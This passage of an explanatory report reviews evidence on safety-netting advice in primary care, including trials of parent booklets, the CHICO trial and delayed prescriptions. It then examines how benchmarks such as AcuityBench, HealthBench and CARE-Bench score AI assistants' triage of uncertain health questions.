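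The rule resembles a conditional warning for the doctor. It pairs an event that the practice can check with an action to take. Because it does not depend on anyone spotting a particular symptom, it can help with vague illnesses that have no good red flag. In one of the remote incidents, a 63-year-old woman rang several times with diarrhoea, hip pain, palpitations and other symptoms. Her practice told her that anxiety was the likely cause, but she had advanced ovarian cancer.

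*The Shared Safety Net Action Plan (SSNAP)* cites a study of 3,298 British patients whose cancer was diagnosed as an emergency. Of these, 41% had seen a GP at least three times in the preceding weeks and months, which suggests that a third visit is an opportunity to detect cancer earlier. The three-visit rule would not have applied to the other 59%, who had fewer visits. The figure also does not show how likely a patient on a third visit is to have cancer. Most people who return with the same symptom do not have it, so a third visit is a reason for the GP to reconsider the diagnosis but not to refer everyone.

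Three visits are also too many for an illness that develops quickly, such as meningococcal disease, which might kill a child before a third contact. Out-of-hours services told Payne and colleagues that they use a stricter rule of thumb for children and see the child in person if the parent rings back.

The rule also depends on someone counting the visits, which is hard because a patient may see three different doctors, describe the problem differently each time or mention it only as the last of several complaints. An electronic alert for repeated visits could help, although practice staff did not consider such alerts important when researchers asked them. The rule also does not help patients who feel too dismissed to come back.

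### Who carries the responsibility

Critics can fairly object that safety-netting moves responsibility from a trained doctor to an anxious patient. If the patient returns too late, the doctor can point to the advice recorded in the notes, and clinicians give the advice partly for legal protection. Cox and colleagues include interviews with 28 GPs about serious infections in older people. Sharing responsibility in this way made these GPs less anxious. Friedemann Smith and colleagues report that clinicians often want patients to take charge of follow-up if they can. Some patients accept this when they have enough information, while others want the doctor to be more active.

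Many patients and parents nevertheless take the advice as permission to seek help again. In the emergency department study, 31% of parents said without prompting that it was important to hear they could return. The mother of a two-year-old with gastroenteritis felt at ease because she was allowed to call at any time. This permission may be the most useful part of the advice for someone who is afraid of wasting the doctor's time.

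The wording determines how much responsibility the patient receives. Edwards and colleagues found 34 pieces of advice of the type "you come back", 29 of the type "I will have another look at it", and 24 that combined the two. In 72 of the 93 pieces, the clinician directed the patient back to the same GP or practice. But 24 pieces used weak words such as "can" or "could", about as many as used "must" or "should". Permission such as "you can ring us" suits a mild worry, but a parent whose child won't wake needs an instruction.

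Some responsibility has to move to the person at home, because only they can see what happens overnight. The doctor must still decide whether it is safe to wait, explain what to watch for and make sure the patient can get help. The objection is strongest when the doctor leaves these tasks to the patient as well. In one of the remote incidents, staff left a clinical judgement to a man with chronic lung disease and worsening breathlessness. They asked him whether his problem was an emergency without telling him what would count as one. He said no, they booked him in for two weeks later, and he died before the appointment.

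Telling patients they can ring back also helps little if nobody answers, and the GP who gives this advice relies on someone else to staff the phone line. In March 2020, callers to England's emergency COVID telephone service failed to get through about half the time. That was an exceptional month, but Swedish patients also described going to emergency departments because their primary care centre had no appointments.

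Some patients can't take on the task at all. The Swedish doctors were reluctant to leave it to older people with several illnesses and many medicines, and preferred to book a visit or admit them for observation. For other patients, a practice can share the work. On a busy Monday with no appointments left, a British duty doctor asked a member of staff to ring a patient who had had abdominal pain for a week, check whether the patient could wait until the next day, and give basic safety-netting advice. The patient still had to watch for changes overnight but did not have to make the first call.

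## What trials have found

Unlike incident reports, trials compare outcomes between patients given better advice and patients given usual care. Most trials of safety-netting advice have involved children with infections. They have measured antibiotic use, return visits and how often parents answered questions correctly, because serious illnesses missed at a first visit are too rare to measure in a trial of ordinary size.

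### Thirty studies of sick children

*Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2024) combined 30 studies from 11 high-income countries. Seventeen took place in children's emergency departments and the rest in general practice or similar settings. Respiratory infections were the most common complaint. The review defined safety-netting advice widely enough to include leaflets about the misuse of antibiotics.

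The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. Written advice had an odds ratio of 0.66 for antibiotic prescribing. If doctors would otherwise prescribe antibiotics for 25% of children, this would reduce the share to about 18%. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how imprecise each estimate is.

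| Outcome, compared with usual care | Written advice | Other forms of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic prescribing | 0.66 (0.53 to 0.82) | Little evidence |
| Antibiotics taken | 0.39 (0.27 to 0.58), from one trial | Little evidence |
| Return visits | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.87) | No reduction shown |
| Parents' knowledge | 1.18 to 1.62, no clear improvement | 2.33 to 4.52 for video, spoken and online advice |
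| Parents' satisfaction | 1.85 (0.48 to 7.08), no clear improvement | 1.94 to 4.08 for videos and online modules |

The method is a network meta-analysis, which can also compare two kinds of advice that no trial has compared directly. For example, some trials compared written advice with usual care (0.66), and others compared written advice plus questions about the parents' concerns with usual care (1.89). Dividing 0.66 by 1.89 gives 0.35, which estimates the result of a trial comparing the two kinds of advice directly. This works only if the two sets of trials were alike in everything else that affects prescribing, such as how ill the children were.

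Burvenich and colleagues rate the certainty of the 0.66 estimate as very low, and the results of the three studies behind it vary widely. They ranked the combination of written and spoken advice first for reducing prescriptions, but this ranking rests on one study with 36 participants. Its odds ratio could be anywhere from 0.08 to 2.00, so the combination might double the odds of a prescription. The result for return visits is also uncertain, because an earlier Cochrane review of two trials found no change in them.

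Written advice reduced antibiotic prescribing without clearly improving parents' knowledge, probably because the booklets changed what doctors did. A doctor decides about antibiotics during the consultation, before the parent has read anything at home, and a booklet gives the doctor something else to offer. A fall in prescribing is therefore poor evidence that parents will recognise a warning sign later.

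### A booklet with training

The clearest success came from a trial in 61 general practices in Wales and England, reported in *Effect of using an interactive booklet about childhood respiratory tract infections* (Francis, Butler and colleagues, 2009). The researchers randomised whole practices because a GP who had learned from the booklet could not set that knowledge aside when seeing patients in the control group. The trial included 558 children aged six months to 14 years who had been ill for a week or less with a cough, cold, sore throat or earache, and excluded those with suspected pneumonia or another serious illness.

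In one group of practices, clinicians took online training and went through an eight-page booklet with parents, who then took it home. The training encouraged clinicians to ask about parents' main concerns and expectations, and to discuss how long the illness would last and when to bring the child back.

Clinicians in the booklet group prescribed antibiotics for 19.5% of the children, compared with 40.8% in the other practices. Parents in the two groups were about equally satisfied and reassured. The main outcome was whether children returned for a face-to-face visit within two weeks. In the booklet group 12.9% did, compared with 16.2% of the others. The true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of 9.3 percentage points to an increase of 2.7. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 20% to 10%, so it was too small to show whether a three-point difference was real.

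Seven children later went into hospital or an assessment unit, three from the booklet group and four from the other, and none stayed longer than two nights. This is reassuring about the children in the trial, but seven admissions are far too few to show that the booklet is safe or that it helps detect serious illness sooner.

### A booklet that most doctors did not use

In *Booklet for Childhood Fever in Out-of-Hours Primary Care* (2018), De Bont, Dinant and colleagues tried something similar on a much larger scale and with less training. They randomised 20 Dutch out-of-hours centres, which saw 25,355 feverish children over about seven months. Doctors at ten of the centres had a booklet with traffic-light warning signs, information on how long common infections usually last, and advice on antibiotics, paracetamol, rashes and fits. These doctors received brief instructions by email and could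 choose whether to use the booklet.

Doctors at the centres with the booklet used it for 28.5% of the children. They prescribed antibiotics for 23.5% of all the children they saw, compared with 25.2% at the other centres, a difference that could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.90, 0.79 to 1.02). Among the 3,407 children whose doctor used the booklet, 21.9% were prescribed antibiotics, a statistically significant difference from usual care.

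However, doctors chose which families received the booklet, so the second comparison is not randomised. About 25% of the children who got it had fever without a more specific diagnosis, compared with 18% of all children at the same centres. Doctors rarely prescribe antibiotics for such fevers, so part of the difference in prescribing may reflect which children got the booklet.

De Bont and colleagues tried to correct for this with a complier analysis, which compares the children who received the booklet with the children at the other centres who would have received it. Nobody can identify that second group, so they assumed that the booklet made no difference to children who didn't get it. They then attributed the whole gap between the centres to the 28.5% who did, which increased the estimated difference from 1.7 percentage points to about 6. The resulting odds ratio was 0.71 (0.63 to 0.79).

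This result is less conclusive than it looks. Scaling up the effect also scales up the uncertainty, and the original gap may be due to chance. The interval is narrow partly because the software could not account for the fact that children at the same centre tend to receive similar treatment.

The trial's results are compatible with anything from 21% lower odds of a prescription to 2% higher for parents with access to the booklet. *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children*, a later analysis of the trial's data, therefore goes slightly too far in describing the booklet as ineffective because access alone did not change prescribing. Training may explain why the Welsh and English booklet did better. *Effectiveness of general practitioner online training and an information booklet for parents* (2018) also reports less prescribing when GPs received training along with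 a booklet.

The Dutch booklet did not change how often children came back. About 5.5% in each group returned to an out-of-hours centre within two weeks. In a telephone survey, fewer parents at the booklet centres said they would consult again for a similar illness (76% versus 84%). But repeat visits to the centres over the six-month study were almost equally common in the two groups, so parents' stated intentions are a weak substitute for visit counts.

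In the survey, only 2.8% of parents at the usual-care centres, which did not use the booklet, reported receiving written information or a referral to a website.

### CHICO: 294 practices and no overall effect

The CHICO trial built safety-netting advice into patients' electronic records. *Multi-faceted intervention to improve management of antibiotics for children* (Blair, Young and colleagues, 2023) reports that the trial randomised 294 English practices, which had registered 5% of the country's children under ten. Clinicians in 144 of them could use a package in which they asked about the parents' concerns, entered features such as temperature and wheeze to estimate the child's risk of hospital admission, and printed a personalised leaflet with safety-netting advice. If the risk was very low, the software displayed a message that more than 99.6% of such children recover at home and suggested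 no antibiotic or a delayed prescription.

Over a year, pharmacies dispensed 155 antibiotic items per 1,000 registered children at practices with the package and 157 at the others. After adjustment for earlier dispensing, the rate ratio was 1.011 (0.992 to 1.029), so the trial found no reduction. Hospital admissions for respiratory infections were 13 per 1,000 with the package and 15 without it. The results ruled out a rise in admissions of more than 1%, the limit the researchers had set in advance for accepting the package as no less safe.

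The pandemic disrupted the trial. After March 2020, dispensing halved in both groups and clinicians almost stopped using the package, which was designed for face-to-face visits. The researchers estimate that clinicians used it in about one in four eligible consultations over the whole trial. Of the 121 practices that reported their use, 20 never used it.

When the researchers left out the pandemic months, practices with the package dispensed about 3% fewer antibiotics than the others (rate ratio 0.967, 0.946 to 0.989). They added this analysis after the trial was under way, and it was one of many. In another, limited to practices that had used the package often enough, dispensing was 5% higher, though the timing of the pandemic distorted that comparison. Blair and colleagues do not consider the possible reduction clinically relevant and do not recommend widespread use of the package.

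### Why asking about worries went with more antibiotics

In the network meta-analysis, written advice combined with questions about parents' concerns was associated with more prescribing than usual care (odds ratio 1.89, 1.34 to 2.67). This estimate comes from two trials with 1,516 participants. The result is awkward because good safety-netting should respond to parents' fears.

Doctors may mistake a parent's worry for a request for antibiotics. A mother who says "I'm worried about his chest", for example, may want an examination. *Improved diagnostic management of children with acute infections*, an analysis of a Latvian trial, mentions this kind of misunderstanding. Francis and colleagues cite research in which clinicians overestimated how many parents wanted antibiotics and prescribed more when they believed a parent expected them.

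Both trials also tested more than the questions. In Lemiengre, Verbakel and colleagues (2018), *Reducing inappropriate antibiotic prescribing for children in primary care*, some doctors could also use a blood test. Blair, Turnbull and colleagues (2017), *Feasibility cluster randomised controlled trial of a within-consultation intervention*, reported the feasibility trial for CHICO, which ran in 32 practices and included a rule for predicting risk. The CHICO researchers later acknowledged that the two groups in this trial had differed in how readily they recruited less unwell children. If the comparison practices enrolled healthier children, they would have prescribed less regardless of what anyone asked the parents.

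Other trials make it unlikely that the questions themselves were the cause. Clinicians in Francis's trial also learned to explore parents' concerns, and they prescribed half as many antibiotics as the comparison group. The full CHICO trial included the same questions and found no difference. A doctor who asks what worries a parent probably also needs to ask what the parent was hoping for, and to have something other than a prescription to offer. Dropping the question would be a mistake, since a parent's concern is one of the better signs of serious infection.

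### Delayed prescriptions

The best-tested conditional instruction in this field is the delayed prescription. The doctor prescribes antibiotics and tells the parent to use them only if the child gets worse or has not improved after a few days. The instruction specifies an event, a time and an action, and the parent already has the prescription needed to follow it.

*A trial-based cost-effectiveness analysis of antibiotic prescription strategies* (Mas-Dalmau, Pérez-Lacasta and colleagues, 2023) analysed a Spanish trial in 39 primary care centres. The trial included children aged 2 to 14 with a sore throat, sinusitis, bronchitis or a middle-ear infection, but only if the paediatrician had reasonable doubt about whether they needed an antibiotic.

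The researchers randomised the children to an immediate prescription, a delayed one or none. Parents in the delayed group received structured advice on when to start the antibiotic and when to consider coming back. Parents in the no-prescription group also received structured advice on when to come back, so both groups had a safety net. Judging by the percentages in the table, each group had about 140 children.

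| | Immediate prescription | Delayed prescription | No prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started an antibiotic later | Does not apply | 25% | 5% |
| Returned to the practice | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| Needed special care, such as a hospital visit | 2 children | 1 child | 2 children |
| Days with severe symptoms | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Days with moderate symptoms | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Cost per child, including parents' time | €110 | €101 | €97 |

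About three quarters of the families given a delayed prescription never used an antibiotic, and their children were ill for about as long as the other children. Parents can evidently follow an instruction to wait, at least when they can act without asking anyone's permission.

Mas-Dalmau and colleagues conclude that delayed prescribing was the most cost-effective option, but compared with no prescription, it gave patients the equivalent of only about three more hours of full health over 30 days. They also put the cost of antibiotic resistance at just 20 cents per prescription. If the long-term cost is much higher, giving no prescription might be the better choice.

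Two odds ratios for antibiotic use in Burvenich's tables, 27 and 766, are easy to read in the wrong direction. A child's odds of taking antibiotics were 27 times as high with an immediate prescription as with a delayed one. In a separate set of trials, in which parents also had written advice, the odds were 766 times as high with an immediate prescription as with none. The review's text lists both figures among the reductions, but they are consistent with the other ratios only if immediate prescribing meant more antibiotic use. The ratios are so large because nearly every family with an immediate prescription uses it.

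One of the trials behind the 766, led by Little and published in 2001, compared delayed with immediate antibiotics in 284 children with middle-ear infections. All the parents received written advice. The odds of taking antibiotics in the delayed group were about a hundredth of those in the immediate group. In an American emergency department, 206 children with middle-ear infections received written advice with either a delayed prescription or no prescription. The odds of taking antibiotics were 3.7 times as high with the delayed prescription, so having a prescription at hand encourages use.

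The Spanish analysis, which Little also co-authored, summarises a later pooled analysis of individual patients' records from several studies. Symptoms were about as severe with delayed antibiotics as with immediate ones but lasted slightly longer. Compared with no prescription, delayed prescribing was associated with fewer return visits, fewer complications and more satisfied patients. The finding on complications is the least certain because complications are so rare. In the Spanish trial, five children needed special care, and one case more or less would have changed how the groups ranked.

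The effect of the explanation itself is also uncertain. One trial of 81 children with ear infections compared delayed prescriptions with and without spoken advice. The advice seemed to reduce antibiotic use, but the plausible range for the odds ratio was 0.01 to 1.55, which includes no effect.

Trials of delayed prescribing test only part of what safety-netting is for. The antibiotic treats a possible bacterial cause of the illness the doctor already suspects, whereas a warning about meningitis is meant to reveal a wrong diagnosis. A parent with antibiotics at home might even start them when the child becomes drowsy, instead of calling for help.

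### Apps, videos and advice after emergency visits

Digital advice could reach parents before they see a clinician. Donovan, Wilcox and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2019 for their review, *Do digital interventions for parents of acutely ill children improve treatment-seeking behaviour?*, and found only three studies. None showed that a digital tool reduced the use of urgent care, and none reported whether any child came to harm.

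Children's On Call was an American app that gave advice without assessing the child. In a pilot trial of 98 parents at an emergency department, 35% of those offered the app used it, while 73% of those offered a book and video used the book. The app was easy to understand for 26%, compared with 95% for the book. Non-urgent emergency visits over the next six months did not differ between the groups. The app used jargon and complex sentences, and more than half of the parents had low health literacy, so the trial is mainly evidence against a badly written app.

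The other two tools gave advice on how urgently to seek care. SORT for Kids, an American website for flu-like illness, correctly identified 14 of the 15 children who needed emergency care. It also flagged 236 of the 271 who did not, so the result was almost the same as advising every family to go to hospital.

A Dutch app called Should I See a Doctor? was more discriminating. Researchers compared its advice with a nurse's telephone assessment for 126 of its 4,456 users, and the two agreed in 81% of cases. Judged against the nurse's assessment, which could also be wrong, the app under-triaged 11% of cases and over-triaged 8%. None of the under-triaged cases seemed life-threatening. Most users were adults or older children. Only 56% of people told to wait and see intended to follow the advice, compared with 75% of those told to contact their GP in the daytime, and the researchers did not report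 what either group did.

Trials in emergency departments have tested simpler aids, such as discharge videos and leaflets, and in one study a staff member went through the instructions. Video had the largest effect on parents' knowledge in Burvenich's network meta-analysis. Two trials, one of written advice and one of a video, followed families for about a year and found no difference in return visits. The material could still help, because a parent may need to remember it only for the next two nights.

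### Very little outside childhood infections

All the results from the network meta-analysis come from acutely ill children in high-income countries, mostly with infections. The reviewers excluded studies aimed at children with chronic diseases. The booklet trials, CHICO and the Spanish trial covered a narrower range of illnesses: fevers, coughs, sore throats and earaches. These usually clear up within days or weeks, and antibiotics often do little for them. The trials therefore do not directly support claims that safety-netting advice leads to earlier diagnosis of cancer, prevents deaths from heart attacks or helps older people with several illnesses.

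Francis and colleagues cite trials in adults in which leaflets on chest infections reduced return visits and antibiotic prescribing. The leaflets gave the expected duration and simple self-help measures. These trials were also about infections, so they don't supply the missing evidence on other conditions.

Two newer trials test safety-netting as part of a package, so neither can isolate its effect. The Belgian ARON trial compares usual care with a package for acutely ill children that contains a standard examination, a finger-prick blood test and safety-netting advice. ThinkCancer!, in Wales, gives whole general practices a workshop on earlier cancer diagnosis, and each practice draws up a safety-netting plan.

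### Fewer return visits may be good or bad

Trials often treat a return visit as a failure. Francis and colleagues chose return visits as their main outcome because many are unnecessary and cost the health service money. *Point-of-Care C-Reactive Protein Testing to Reduce Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections*, a review of a blood test for inflammation, lists return visits as a harm. For every eight patients tested, one fewer received an immediate antibiotic, and for every 27 tested, one more made a return visit.

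Safety-netting advice is meant to bring some patients back. In the invented example of a thousand patients, 114 returned, of whom 16 were seriously ill, and the total cost was 174. Suppose 30 fewer patients return after a new leaflet is introduced. If all 30 are well, the total cost falls to 144. If eight of them are seriously ill, it rises to 304. A trial that counted only return visits would show the same 26% reduction in both cases, and the leaflet might be judged a success in either.

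Delayed prescribing is another complication because a parent who starts the antibiotic at home may not need to come back. The number of visits then falls without anyone having examined the child again, which is good if the child has an ear infection but dangerous if the diagnosis was wrong.

None of these trials reports both how many of the seriously ill children came back in time and how many of the others came back unnecessarily. These figures correspond to the benefit and the cost in the decision model, and researchers could learn more by reporting them separately.

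### How large a trial would need to be

The first of those figures is hard to obtain. Of the 6,703 children in the traffic-light study, only eight or nine were admitted to hospital with a serious illness two or more days after seeing the GP. Advice to follow at home could therefore have made a difference for roughly one child in 800.

Suppose half of these children return in time after usual advice, and three quarters do after better advice. One child in 1,600 would then arrive too late with usual advice, and one in 3,200 with better advice. A trial would need about 75,000 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A trial that randomised whole practices, as most of these trials do, would need more, because patients at the same practice resemble one another.

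At these rates, we would expect fewer than one such child in a trial the size of Francis's. De Bont's trial would have about eight late arrivals at the usual-care centres and six at the centres with the booklet, allowing for how seldom doctors used it. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference of two.

CHICO covered enough children, but it counted all hospital admissions for respiratory infection. An admission may mean that a parent recognised a warning sign and came in early, or that nobody noticed until the child was very ill. The advice may therefore have changed how soon ill children arrived, even though admission rates were similar. The similar rates make it less likely that the package caused many extra serious illnesses, but clinicians didn't use it often enough to test this well.

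Routine records can make very large trials affordable. Gulliford, Prevost and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness and safety of electronically delivered prescribing feedback and decision support*, used a trial of general practices to study the safety of prescribing fewer antibiotics across a whole population. A similar trial of safety-netting would need to record the advice given and how ill the child was on arrival at hospital. GPs' notes leave out much of their spoken advice. A standard leaflet with an automatic record of each use, as in CHICO, would at least show who had received the written advice.

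## How AI assistants handle uncertain health questions: benchmarks, experiments and real conversations

Many people now describe their symptoms to an AI assistant before they see a doctor. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. It also cites a study of Microsoft's Copilot in which questions about people's own symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most surgeries are closed.

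An AI assistant answering an uncertain health question is in much the same position as a GP assessing a feverish child, except that it cannot examine anyone and learns what happened next only if the user writes again. One advantage is that its advice is already in writing, so the user can reread it during the night.

Researchers have mostly tested whether assistants recommend the right level of care (such as staying at home, seeing a doctor or going to hospital) at the time of the question. They have rarely scored whether the answer also includes a sign to watch for, a deadline and what to do then. A model could do well on most of these tests without giving any safety-netting advice.

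### The ChatGPT Health test

ChatGPT Health is a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions. In February 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, based on 960 answers to 60 short cases written by clinicians. They graded the answers on four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

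The tool under-triaged 52% of the clear emergencies and over-triaged 65% of the cases that people could have managed at home. The abstract also gives figures of 48% for emergencies and 35% for non-urgent cases, which are almost certainly the shares of correct answers rather than error rates. Cases in the top and bottom triage levels can be misjudged in only one direction, so the remaining answers must be correct. Hua and colleagues quote exact error rates of 51.6% and 64.8%, which leave 48.4% and 35.2%, matching the abstract's figures when rounded.

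The 960 answers cover 60 cases, with 16 answers per case. The percentages are therefore based on far fewer separate emergencies than the number of answers suggests, and a few badly handled cases could account for much of the 52%.

Grading on four levels also hides differences that matter to a patient. Suppose the right level for a child is a doctor's appointment within 24–48 hours. One assistant replies "See a doctor tomorrow." Another adds "but call an ambulance if you can't wake him properly." Both get full marks, although only the second has told the parent what to do if the child gets worse overnight. If the patient already needs emergency care, this kind of warning does not make up for the wrong level, as the case of the woman with a blood clot after her caesarean section showed.

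### Choosing a level and writing a reply

Chatbots usually answer questions about symptoms with a few paragraphs rather than an urgency grade. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of answer. It used 914 cases from five public sources, including the ChatGPT Health vignettes and posts from an online forum where people ask doctors questions. About a quarter of the cases already had a usable label. Twenty emergency physicians rated the rest on the same four levels, with five rating each case.

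The researchers tested 12 models:

- GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI
- Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic
- Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from Google
- Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, which anyone can download.

Each model first chose a level for the case and then, separately, replied as it would to a user. GPT-4.1 classified each reply by the level it conveyed. The table shows results for five of the models on the 527 cases with a single agreed level. Half of these cases were emergencies.

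| Model | Too urgent, choosing a level | Not urgent enough, choosing a level | Too urgent, written reply | Not urgent enough, written reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 16.5% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 35.7% |

All 12 models over-triaged less and under-triaged more when they wrote a reply than when they chose a triage level. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate at choosing a level, but a quarter of its replies conveyed too little urgency. The models could evidently identify many emergencies whose urgency they understated in their replies.

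In the emergencies, replies often began with a mild recommendation, such as contacting a doctor, and listed the reasons for going to hospital further down. The judge scored only the main recommendation, so these replies counted as under-triage despite their conditional warnings. The judge's instructions classed a reply that advised seeking care only if things got worse as "monitor at home".

That is a fair way to score a clear emergency, since the patient already has the signs that matter. Some patients might find their symptom in the list and go to hospital, but others would stop reading after the first line. The study didn't test what patients would do. Two of the researchers also rated a sample of replies on the judge's scale, and they agreed on only 73% of those both could rate. If two people who know the scale often disagree about how urgent a reply is, a frightened parent could easily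 misread it too.

The results also suggest that the ChatGPT Health vignettes were not unreasonably hard. On the 44 with a single correct level, the 12 models chose correctly between 50% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 89% (GPT-4.1) of the time. Most of these cases were therefore solvable by general-purpose models, though this doesn't show how ChatGPT Health itself would do in the same set-up.

### Emergencies that depend on a missing fact

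HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading the model's next reply in each one. The conversations about emergency referral fall into three groups: emergent, non-emergent and conditionally emergent. In the last group, whether the user needs emergency care depends on something they haven't mentioned.

Criteria written for a particular conversation can reward a reply for asking about an unknown fact, or for saying what to do if it turns out to be true. They are harder to use elsewhere, and *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 14% of HealthBench's criteria are reusable across cases. HealthBench's overall score also mixes emergency advice with qualities such as accuracy and completeness. OpenAI's o3 had the best score when HealthBench was released, 60%, but that figure doesn't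 show how often the model gave a usable conditional warning.

Linzmayer and colleagues took 180 conditionally emergent conversations from HealthBench and excluded 60, mostly because they contained too little information to choose a level. One excluded conversation contained only "infant crying 2 hours".

Dropping the case of an infant who has been crying for two hours makes sense in a test of triage levels, because no single level is right for every such infant. But a parent may well give an assistant only that description. A good reply would ask the baby's age, whether the baby is feeding and whether there is a fever. In the same message, it would list the signs that mean going to hospital straight away. The exclusions remove many of the cases in which conditional advice would be most useful.

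### When physicians disagree

Physicians' ratings of 217 AcuityBench cases differed too much to give a single answer. An assistant that identified these cases as uncertain would have good reason to give conditional advice. Linzmayer and colleagues pooled up to 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 91% of the disputed cases, more than half of the answers gave the same urgency level, while physicians reached similar agreement in only 8%. The models also tended to recommend more urgent care than the physicians did.

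A model that always recommends an appointment within 24–48 hours isn't necessarily certain, and might still explain in a written reply that the case could go either way. The comparison used only the chosen levels, so it can't show whether the models would express such doubt.

GPT-5.4 explained the physicians' disagreements well when the researchers showed it each disputed case with the ratings and asked what separated the competing levels. An emergency physician who had not rated the cases then reviewed 20 of the most disputed ones. The physician scored GPT-5.4's account of the deciding question at 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with its choice of level in only 10 of the 20 cases.

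In one case, a person had unequal pupils after a blow to the head. In both the physician's answer and GPT-5.4's, the decision depended on whether the difference was new. The physician would have sent the person to the emergency department, while GPT-5.4 chose monitoring at home. In another case, someone had walked through a doorway near a bat, and the decision depended on whether it could have touched her. Here GPT-5.4 chose the emergency department and the physician chose home.

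The deciding question may be more useful to an assistant than the level. Many of the 20 questions concerned facts that the user could supply immediately, such as whether a headache was unlike previous ones. The person with unequal pupils could check an old photograph for the same difference. An assistant should ask about facts like these rather than turn them into warnings. Conditional warnings are better suited to signs that might appear only later. For example, if a user's lip has swollen after an injury and a new medicine, an assistant could warn that swelling of the tongue or throat would point to a dangerous allergic reaction.

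This evidence comes from one reviewer, 20 cases and a model that had been told the physicians disagreed. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 invented disagreements about 40 cases on which the physicians had all agreed. It still chose the right level for 18 of the 20 harmless cases, but for only 14 of the 20 emergencies. A model prompted to look for doubt can therefore sometimes find it in a clear emergency, where a conditional warning would cause a dangerous delay.

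### Advice before questions

A GP usually asks several questions before giving any advice. Hua and colleagues built CARE-Bench to test whether models do the same. It contains 500 cases adapted from medical consultations and online questions to doctors. The model receives the patient's information in up to three stages and has to reply at each one. In one case, a patient first describes abdominal pain, back pain and frequent urination. In her second message, she adds that a clinic has found blood in her urine but no infection, and that she feels faint whenever she stands up. By then, the right advice is to seek urgent care the same day.

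The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages held back for testing. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash Lite, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-32B, Llama 4 Scout, and two medical models, MedGemma 27B and HuatuoGPT-o1. Each model replied once to the patient's words alone and once with a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about the next step. GPT-5.5 then sorted the replies into four actions. The table gives the average across the models.

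| Right action at that stage | Correct without the instruction | Correct with it | Most common mistake with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | 19.0% | 33.5% | Recommended non-urgent care |
| Self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% | Recommended non-urgent care |
| Non-urgent professional care | 47.8% | 73.4% | Asked for more information |
| Urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% | Recommended non-urgent care |

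The benchmark's main score runs from 0 to 100 and gives the four actions equal weight. The models scored between 31 and 50 without the instruction and between 47 and 63 with it. They were much better at identifying urgent cases than at identifying when more information was needed. When the patient's information was complete, they chose the right action 74% of the time with the instruction. They were right at every stage of a case only 35% of the time.

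Some of the early mistakes are less serious than they look. In more than half of the second-stage messages, the right action was a non-urgent appointment, so a model that recommended one at the first stage had often just given the right advice one message early. The main harm comes when the user stops writing because the question seems settled and never mentions the detail that would have changed the advice.

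The results also show a trade-off between missed illness and false alarms. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases (9.8%), but it wrongly recommended urgent care in 16.5% of the others. Suppose 1,000 people write to an assistant with these error rates and 10 of them need urgent care. The assistant would recommend urgent care to about 9 of those 10 and about 163 of the other 990, so about 5% of the people who got that recommendation would need it. The false-alarm rate might be lower with everyday questions, since the researchers chose many cases close to the boundary between two actions.

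The models may serve parents worse than other users. In stages written from a parent's point of view, they missed 66% of the urgent cases even with the instruction, compared with 22% when patients wrote about themselves. This difference is tentative and needs a larger test, because only 23 stages took a parent's point of view and not all of them were urgent.

### What CARE-Bench does with safety-netting

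CARE-Bench has an explicit rule for conditional advice, which Hua and colleagues call "future-contingent safety-netting". Advice to go to hospital if a certain sign appears does not count as recommending urgent care unless the patient already has the sign. The rule is sensible because otherwise almost every careful answer would count as over-triage. It also means "rest and drink plenty" gets the same score as "rest and drink plenty, but call a doctor today if you stop passing urine".

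Many of the cases were built from doctors' conditional warnings. Of the 197 stages where urgent care was right, 120 got that label from a conditional instruction in the original consultation. When the instruction was vague, such as "if symptoms worsen, go to hospital", GPT-5.5 invented a plausible way for the symptoms to worsen and put it in the patient's next message.

The benchmark therefore tests whether a model reacts correctly when a patient reports the warning sign, but not whether it had told the patient to look out for it. The invented patient always reports the sign, but a real one might not know that it matters. The model also sees all the patient's messages together, without its own earlier replies, so good advice at the first stage cannot affect the second.

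The models' instruction also steered them away from safety-netting. It included "Give the patient the appropriate next action now" but didn't mention what to watch for later. Replies were limited to about 225 words, which could cut off warnings placed near the end. The researchers estimate that the limit might have changed the scores of up to 9% of replies.

They give one example of what an assistant writes without such a limit. In May 2026, they told ChatGPT (using GPT-5.5) "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The answer began with advice to sit or lie down, followed by instructions to call 911 if the dizziness was new or severe, or came with any of a dozen other signs. It ended with questions about eating, drinking, headache and walking.

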